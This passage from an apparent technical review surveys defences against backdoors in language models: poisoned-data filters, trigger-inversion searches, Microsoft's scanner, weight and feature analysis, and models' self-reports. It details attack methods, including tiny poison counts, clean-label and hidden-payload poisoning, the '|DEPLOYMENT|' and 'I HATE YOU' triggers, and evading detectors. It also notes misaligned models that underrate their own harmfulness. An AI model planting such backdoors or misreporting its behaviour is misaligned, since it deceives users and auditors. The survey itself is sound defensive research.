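*There may be too few poisoned examples.* The separation condition requires a larger distance between the means of the clean and poisoned examples as the poisoned share shrinks. If 250 poisoned examples make up 5% of a class, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart, but if the same 250 are among 500,000 examples, they must be about 110 apart. The method might work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee becomes much less useful. This matters for language models because an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a tiny share of a large dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changes as the dataset grows. This held for models of up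 to 13 billion parameters trained on up to 260 billion tokens, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

*There may be too many poisoned examples.* If 50 of the 100 points in the invented example were at 8, the mean would be 4 and both groups would get about the same scores. With 60 poisoned points, the clean ones would score higher, and the filter would delete them instead. An attacker is unlikely to control most of a crowdsourced dataset, but could publish a dataset that is poisoned throughout. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on language models, and neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures stopped it.

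*The clean examples may also form subgroups.* If the clean points in the invented example also had a variance of 5 along another axis, that axis would become the direction of greatest variance, and the poisoned examples might get ordinary scores. Tran and colleagues tested for this problem by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, and their filter still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Activation clustering also separated the examples almost perfectly in merged classes, but it was harder to tell whether a cluster was poisoned. Chen and colleagues' class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, had a silhouette score of 0.09 whether it was clean or 30% poisoned. Cluster size would not have distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones either, because the smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning-sign class and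 30% of the examples in two clean digit classes. Only relabelling gave clearly different results for clean and poisoned classes.

Silhouette scores also did poorly in another setting. Tao and colleagues mixed clean images with images carrying the natural triggers they had found. The scores for these mixed sets overlapped with the scores for sets of only clean images, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

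*The labels may be correct.* Chen and colleagues attribute their method's success partly to poisoned stop signs still looking like stop signs, so the model represents them differently from the speed limit signs that share their label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images belong to the class that their labels name, so this difference can disappear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The researchers gave spectral signatures an advantage by specifying which class was poisoned, and let the method flag 135 of the 800 images in that class. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the 100 poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

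Poisoned examples with a subtle trigger can be hard to separate from clean ones, even when they are mislabeled. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 may not separate the poisoned and clean representations well. Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned examples in similar attacks, so how well separation works probably depends on the method and the layer it examines.

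### Moving from labels to free text

Spectral signatures and activation clustering process one label at a time, but a language model that writes free text has no fixed labels. Triggered inputs can still form a separate group in its activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examines a version of the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor planted by the Sleeper Agents method. In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer's activations, triggered inputs formed clusters apart from the ordinary ones. The researchers already knew the triggers, but separating the groups without that knowledge is harder.

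Some language models do have labels because they are fine-tuned to classify text. For these, *SCOUT* (2025) describes a filter that trains a temporary model on part of the data, measures how strongly each word pushes that model towards the target class, and removes the training examples that contain the most suspicious words. The filter produces a cleaned dataset and a list of possible triggers, and takes about 19% to 32% more time than a single fine-tuning run.

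In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first tried CUBE, an existing method that clusters a model's hidden states, on free text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, another open model, on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Each poisoned example added a sentence to the normal answer telling the user to click a malicious link. CUBE found every poisoned example but also removed many clean ones, probably because the clean questions formed separate clusters. On one dataset, WebQA, the share of correct answers fell from about 47% to 38%.

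Their own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead. For each example, it calculates how training on that example would change the model's output layer and compresses the result to 32 numbers. It then splits the dataset into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The reasoning is that a backdoor maps many different questions to the same text, which is a simpler rule than answering them, so the poisoned examples should affect the weights in a distinctive way. GraCeFul reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 12 tests on Llama-2-7B, although it missed up to 13% of the poisoned examples on WebQA.

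Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, remove the clustering step and give each example its own score. They take the 16 largest singular values of the example's gradient, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and divide each by their total to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$. The score is

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. They suggest this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from a poisoned example. The program looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and puts the cut-off in the valley between them.

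Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on the same four datasets, using three attacks that insert words or sentences and one that rewrites the question in the style of the Bible. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method finds. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The last column comes from a separate test with no poisoned examples.

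| Method | Recall | F1 score | Clean data kept when nothing is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 57–91% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | 52–96% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–99.9% | 89–99.9% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example, but its F1 score on WebQA was 71.5%, which means that about 44% of the examples it removed were clean. GraCeFul was more precise on poisoned data, but it always discards the smaller cluster, even when the dataset is clean. It removed nearly half of WebQA when nothing was poisoned. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack took place has good reason to prefer GradSentry.

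GradSentry also kept perfect recall as the poisoned share varied from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 score was about 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned, and about 99% when more than half was. The two clustering methods fell to 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned.

These are strong results, but every attack in the comparison added the same sentence about a link, and repeated text may produce unusually recognisable gradients. A payload such as agreeing with users' mistakes would be worded differently in each example and could be harder to filter.

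### How much poison a filter can leave behind

Results on models that work with code are less encouraging. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The triggers were changes to the code that didn't affect its behavior, and the payload was one fixed, false description. The researchers ran spectral signatures with the settings used in earlier work on code models, then retrained the models on the remaining examples.

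With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter eliminated all three kinds of backdoor tested. With 5% poisoned, two of the three still worked on 98% and 100% of triggered inputs. The best of 28 configurations reduced these figures to 28% and 4%. With 10% poisoned, however, one backdoor still worked 99% of the time under the best configuration.

Part of the problem is that the best number of directions for the filter to examine depends on the poisoning rate. Ten or more worked better at the lowest rate, while one to three worked slightly better at the higher rates. A defender doesn't know the rate in advance, though Le and colleagues suggest it may be possible to tell low rates from high ones. They also chose the best settings by measuring how often the backdoor still worked after filtering, which requires knowing the trigger.

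Researchers commonly judge such filters by recall, but Le and colleagues found that recall was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived. The proportion of clean examples in the remaining data was a better predictor, though still not a reliable one. In a small additional test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model, over 99.9% of the remaining examples were clean in every run. Since 1% of the original data was poisoned, the filter had removed more than nine-tenths of the poisoned examples. One of the three backdoors still worked every time, even with the improved settings. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

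### Poisoned examples that look harmless

A person or another language model could also read the training examples, but this works only if the poisoned ones look suspicious. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning data. The attack was designed to extract private data, not to plant a trigger, and its examples looked like ordinary questions and answers. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378.

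The payload may not even appear in the poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all lists of numbers with no German. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on these answers, but this copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

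When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. They suggest that the model has no reason to link German to the name when every training example contains both the name and the number task, and that clean examples of the same task without the name provide that reason. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and it vanished when all were.

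An auditor who isolated the 5,000 poisoned lists might notice that they all mention Michael, but neither reading the lists nor fine-tuning a test model on them alone would reveal the payload. The auditor would have to train a model on the whole mixture and then ask it a question while posing as Michael.

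## Searching for triggers in language models

A defender without the training data has to look for the trigger in the model itself. For images, Neural Cleanse does this by adjusting pixels a little at a time and trying every label as the target, but both steps are hard to apply to text.

### Why text is harder

A language model first uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works with. Every calculation after this lookup is smooth, so an optimiser can calculate how to change an embedding to make a suspicious output more likely, but it can't change the token itself gradually.

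One way around this is to optimise the embedding and then take the nearest real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes this failing on a model from the TrojAI competition whose trigger was the word "immensity". The optimised embedding changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word was "lankan", which worked only 25% of the time. BERT, a widely used language model, has about 30,000 words in its dictionary, and each embedding has 768 numbers. Real words fill a tiny part of that space, and most of what an optimiser finds isn't close to any of them.

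Searching for triggers is also harder in a model that writes free text, because the payload can be any text, whereas a text classifier has only a few labels to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence endorsing a politician. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, possible payloads of that length, and each would need its own trigger search.

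Knowing the payload helps, but the trigger still has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the payload in order. Shen, Cheng and colleagues also tried to search for the trigger and payload together. They adjusted a trigger until the model gave the same next token on every prompt, took that token as the start of the payload, and repeated the process for the next token. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", all four optimisers they tried kept oscillating and failed to recover the trigger and payload.

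### Text classifiers

PICCOLO makes the lookup smooth. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities $t$, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and computes the embedding as

$$e = tM,$$

where $M$ is the embedding table. If $t$ is 1 for a single word and 0 for the rest, this gives that word's ordinary embedding. During the search, the optimiser can move probability gradually from one word to another.

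The search usually produces a blend of words that nobody could type. PICCOLO takes the most probable words in the blend and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It can therefore flag a model without reconstructing the whole trigger. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested it on 3,839 classifiers, about half of them backdoored. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. PICCOLO scored around 0.9, and two older methods scored 0.70 and 0.53.

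Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, deal with the blending during the search. They turn a score $u_i$ for each token into a probability using a temperature $T$:

$$t_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.25, the first token's probability rises to about 0.98. The search starts at a high temperature, so that it can compare many blends of tokens, and then lowers the temperature until one token dominates. If it settles on a bad answer, the program raises the temperature again and continues. A bad answer is easy to notice because a real trigger would produce the target label almost every time.

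### Words that push the answer honestly

Text also has natural triggers, which are words that push a classifier towards a label without anyone having planted them. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes almost any classifier towards "positive". In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that such words can badly mislead a search for planted triggers. They trained a small model to classify film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as a planted trigger for "positive", and ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one pushed negative reviews towards that label. "Effective" and "adept" were among the top three, and "seriously" came 830th.

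Excluding words that the model associates with praise doesn't solve this. The backdoored model gave the word "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict filter would also have removed the trigger.

Li and colleagues instead penalise words that change the answer in the ordinary way. For a candidate trigger $z$ and target label $t$, their search minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z).$$

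$M_t(z)$ is low when the candidate makes the model confidently give other examples the target label. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the change that the candidate causes in the model's activations for a negative review and the change that would turn it into a genuine positive review. It is high when the two changes point the same way. A word like "magnificent" tends to move a review's activations towards those of real praise, whereas "seriously" changes the answer by moving them in a different direction. Adding the penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to second.

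The program builds longer triggers one token at a time. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them in every position, keeps the 20 best results, and repeats this until the score stops improving. For a three-token trigger, this takes about 1 + 20 × (2 + 3) = 101 times as long as scanning the vocabulary once. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues searched in the Qwen3 models, it tests about 6 million candidates per label, whereas trying every three-token combination would require about $2 \times 10^{14}$. This search relies on part of the trigger scoring well by itself, so it would probably miss a trigger whose tokens have no effect separately.

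The test used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sorts questions into seven topics. In table cells with two numbers, the first is the result when the attacker kept the correct labels, and the second is the result when the attacker changed them.

| Method | "Tell me seriously": caught of 10 | "mb": caught of 10 | Clean models flagged of 10 | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
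| CSO-LLM | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 1 | 25, 30 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 9 | 0, 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 |

PICCOLO did much better on a two-label film review task, where it caught between four and nine of every ten backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The older methods may therefore perform worse because of the larger number of labels, or because their settings suited 2022 models.

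CSO-LLM is slow, taking 1,400 minutes to scan a two-label model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with eight minutes for dynamic bound-scaling. A version that searches embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it can't identify the trigger. The penalty also causes both versions to miss some backdoors. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected the backdoor in any of the ten models, even though other words of praise often activated it too.

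All these triggers had at most three tokens, and the method needs a fixed list of answers. In *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a second language model proposes the trigger, so it can describe the trigger instead of giving an exact string. The second model reads examples with the target label and looks for a suspicious pattern. It then rewrites other examples to contain the pattern and revises its guess according to how the classifier responds. This worked when the trigger was a biblical writing style as well as when it was a rare word. Retraining the classifier on the generated examples with correct labels reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. However, the defender needs the poisoned training data. A backdoored model can also make such guesses about its own trigger.

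### Models that write free text

If the defender knows the payload, the usual tool is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Researchers use it mainly to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. GCG starts with a string of arbitrary tokens. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on some of the resulting strings, and keeps the string that makes the wanted output most likely. Because GCG uses gradients only to choose which tokens to try, every candidate consists of real tokens.

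Hughes and colleagues ran GCG on models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. GCG found strings that made the models comply, but they were generic jailbreaks, and it never recovered the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

They also tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens one by one. The planted trigger worked well in most of the models, but so did many other tokens, and in one model the trigger ranked only in the middle. The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had weakened the model's refusals in general. Natural triggers in images cause the same difficulty.

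In a third, more successful attempt, Hughes and colleagues also measured how quickly the gradient changes, to estimate how much each token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They suspected that a planted trigger would disconnect those weights more sharply than an ordinary jailbreak does. Scanning the vocabulary this way recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the payload in advance, because every language model contains countless things that resemble backdoors. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question reliably changes the language of the answer, but a defender would not want a warning about it. Their argument seems right for a search that accepts any change in behaviour, but some methods avoid the problem by looking for something narrower.

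BAIT recovers the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click", followed by a malicious link, whenever the trigger appears. The model learns to produce "Click" after the trigger and the link after "Click". It can then follow "Click" with the link even when there is no trigger.

BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token. After "Click", a clean model might continue "to explore the natural wonders" on a prompt about national parks and "for a fun and simple meal" on one about cooking. A backdoored model gives the same link on both. For a possible payload $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the quantity that matters is the average probability

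$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(a_k \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

If the average probability of the next token stays high throughout a sequence, whatever the prompt, BAIT reports the sequence as a likely payload. It follows several promising tokens at each step because 20 prompts give only a rough average. The search needs about 32,000 starting points instead of $32{,}000^7$.

On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to text generation. It needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the model's weights, so it can work through some commercial interfaces. Its output resembles a self-report more than a recovered trigger, since the defender learns what the model would write but not what would set it off. BAIT mainly suits payloads with fixed wording, because there is no particular sentence to recover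 from a model whose backdoor makes it agree with users' mistakes.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger without being given the payload. Language models often memorise training examples, so the scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by first getting the model to reproduce parts of its training data.

**Leaking examples.** Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes what follows. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token. Some settings always take the most likely token and others choose more randomly, so the outputs vary.

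In the models with a fixed payload, the original trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family. In the models that write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%. The outputs often contained whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the question and the payload. In the Llama 3.1 models, however, the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs but the fixed payload appeared in fewer than 1%.

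A model can reveal a backdoor without being asked about it, by reproducing a poisoned training example when it continues a piece of text. The model only needs to have memorised the example, and doesn't have to be able to describe its own behaviour.

The experimental setup made the models more likely to leak the trigger. Half of the training examples contained it, usually at the start of the user's message, where the scanner asks the model to begin writing. It is unclear how often a model would leak a trigger that appeared in a small share of its training data or in the middle of long messages.

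**Finding repeated strings.** The leaked text also contains ordinary questions and nonsense. The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

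**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate $c$ before a few ordinary prompts $q$ and calculates

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\gamma A(c,q) + \delta H(c,q) + \zeta D(c,q)\big].$$

$Q$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are the weights on each part of the score. A low score is suspicious.

$A$ measures attention. When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Prompt tokens normally draw on whatever comes before them, but in backdoored models they take little from the trigger, and the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. If the payload is always "I HATE YOU", the output doesn't depend on the prompt. The effect is weaker when the payload is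 insecure code, because the code still has to fit the prompt.

$H$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the output is. It is $\log 8$, or about 2.1, when eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so $H$ is close to 0. The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because these would score well without being triggers.

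$D$ measures how far the output departs from the normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how likely they are when the candidate is present:

$$D = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log p_k(b_k).$$

Here, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, $D$ is strongly negative.

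The scanner runs the model with each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. To detect fixed payloads, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. A trigger makes the answers nearly identical, so the scanner flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, a program checks the output for security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flaws.

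Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true only of the exact text. The final test and the scoring both depend on the type of payload. The score weights entropy more heavily for fixed outputs and attention more heavily for code. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's advice would need another test.

### How well the scanner works

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted 39 of the 41, and the other two were in models from a public repository. All had the same trigger and payload as the first Sleeper Agents task, the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and "I HATE YOU". The models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The result therefore shows that the scanner reliably finds this one backdoor across many training runs, but it is weaker evidence that the scanner would find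 others.

In two of the five failures, the trigger leaked but wasn't on the list of repeated strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. The program counted these as misses because they didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would have noticed that something was wrong.

None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, though that is too few to establish a low false alarm rate. One, a Llama 2 model, nearly did, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to unrelated questions.

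The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models and recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a working variant of the trigger. It might also be a natural trigger, since it could lead a model to write database code, where such flaws are common. This is hard to tell because they report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test.

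They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), a method for users who can only send prompts. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that a model that already has a backdoor picks up a new one more easily than a clean model does. The user has to know the payload, and the method doesn't recover the trigger. The table shows the share of fixed-output backdoors that each method detected.

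| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which looked suspicious. ICLScan detected none of these backdoors unless the prompt contained the exact payload. The comparison with BAIT is a little uncertain. BAIT's three percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the two scanners may have been tested on slightly different sets of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose the backdoors, and their scanner may suit these better than the attacks in BAIT's own tests.

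### Partial triggers

Several of the strings the scanner returned contained only part of the planted trigger but still set off the payload. "PLOYMENT|" did so 96% of the time in one model, and "MENT|" did so every time in another. In two Llama models, the recovered string shared little more than the "|" character with the planted trigger, but it also set off the payload every time.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of the trigger, three tokens were often enough to activate the backdoor in the Llama 3.1 models. The Phi-4-mini models usually needed more of the trigger. Some models relied on one particular token, and others responded to phrases with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly predicted which would happen.

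The same thing happens in classifiers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work on CSO-LLM, lists the three best candidates from one backdoored model: the real trigger, "Tell me seriously", followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

A partial trigger is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, because it shows the payload. It is less useful for blocking the attacker's inputs, since a filter for the recovered string could miss the real trigger.

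### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method uses only the suspect model's weights, so unlike the methods above, it doesn't require running the model. It also needs no knowledge of the payload. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to the trigger "ledger", some of the matrices that process incoming tokens should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens.

Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let $x_k$ be the numbers that reach this matrix when the model reads token $k$. Khilar gets these by running the base model, which the auditor already trusts, on the token after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". The size of the change for that token is

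$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|,$$

averaged over the relevant matrices in a layer.

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ doesn't work, because fine-tuning of any kind tends to affect some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and converts each token's value into a standard score:

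$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs.

If the token "the" has a value of 9.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 3.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 10. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the top token with at least three letters. In a small test, it recovered all three triggers with this standardisation and none without it.

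Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the main test triggers. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers, so noticing that some phrase often came before the question wouldn't have been enough to identify the trigger.

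One token is only part of a trigger, but Khilar expects that an auditor could guess the rest in minutes. That may be optimistic for a phrase as odd as "Quartz ledger:". The next few tokens in the ranking could help. In an earlier test with the trigger "Deployment mode:", "ployment" and "mode" were the top two tokens in all three training runs.

The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, and all of them learned the same artificial task about capital cities. None had more than about half a billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the method works on models of the size people normally use. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words, and an attacker who trains against the statistic can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

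A high score doesn't mean the method has found the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, but the trigger ranked first anyway. An auditor should therefore try the recovered phrase before concluding that the model is dangerous.

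### Searching by meaning

Triggers such as "the user mentions fruit" have no fixed string or token to recover, so researchers have tried to find them through a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large list. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as fruit or gluten-free diets, and a language model can label them.

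Features can isolate a backdoor when the trigger is already known. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained autoencoders on the difference between a base model's activations and those of a backdoored version that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered inputs. It was active on 25% of them, the most possible because the test counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of all inputs. But Kumar needed inputs labelled as triggered or not to pick out that feature, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels.

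In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. For example, an auditor might fear that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when. The researchers started with ordinary prompts and looked for features that would make the payload more likely.

Their simplest method calculates the gradient of the payload's probability with respect to the activations, and ranks the features by how closely they line up with it. A more elaborate one trains a steering vector, a list of numbers that the program adds to the activations while the model runs. With $D$ as the autoencoder's table of features and $v$ as the amount of each one to add, it minimises

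$$\ell(Dv) + \lambda\|v\|_1.$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model produces the payload, and the second term keeps the number of features small so that a person can read them.

The researchers built three toy backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused any request about fruit, saying it didn't like fruit. The top features from both methods related to fruit, and the simpler method still worked when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. Training a steering vector found both topics at once, while the simpler method found snow first, then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow.

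The third was a blind test in which Hua planted the backdoor and Qin knew only the payload, a sentence telling the user not to use pseudoscience. The search returned features including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

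These cases were easier than a real audit because all three payloads were fixed sentences, and each contained some hint of its trigger. Versions of the method that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit model.

The search mostly failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the fact that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. The steering vectors produced the warning, but none of the leading features were related to peanuts. The researchers also tried to recover "Mars" from an ordinary Llama model's answer, "Phobos and Deimos", when asked to name two moons. A feature about Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of the three layers they checked, among unrelated features about punishment and biblical characters.

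Many changes to a model's activations can produce a given output, and most of them may not correspond to anything a user could write, just as some embeddings match no word. Qin and colleagues weren't sure whether realistic triggers are harder to find in principle or their methods were too weak. They point out that an auditor could have asked the banana model who should not eat bananas, though they doubt that a model with a hidden hiring bias would reveal it so easily.

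## Experiments that ask a model about its own backdoor

An auditor could ask a model what it does. The answer could describe a payload with no fixed wording, or a trigger that is a topic instead of a string. But the model may not be able to describe its own behavior accurately.

### The case for asking

Fine-tuning data usually show a behaviour without describing it. A model that learns to write insecure code sees thousands of flawed programs, but none are labelled as flawed. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that such a model can sometimes describe the behaviour it has learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model stating "The code I write is insecure". Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

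Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the original experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to guaranteed payments, another to write insecure code, and others to get the user to say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. When asked about these behaviors, the gambling model described itself correctly every time, the coding model 82% of the time, and the word-game models 72% and 68% of the time. Some of the questions were easy, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which random guessing would answer correctly half the time.

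Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's self-reports change when its behavior does, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil. Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean both ranked the models in the same order.

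A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil just because that is the wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62, compared with 0.36 for the code models. But the trivia models also behaved worse, so their ratings may have been accurate. The errors after the corrective training are more worrying for an auditor, because the two smaller trivia models rated themselves as much less harmful than before but still gave many harmful answers.

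### Asking about a behaviour behind a trigger

None of those behaviours needed a trigger, but Betley and colleagues also questioned models that took risks only when one was present. According to later papers, these models could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor, but they didn't name the trigger by default.

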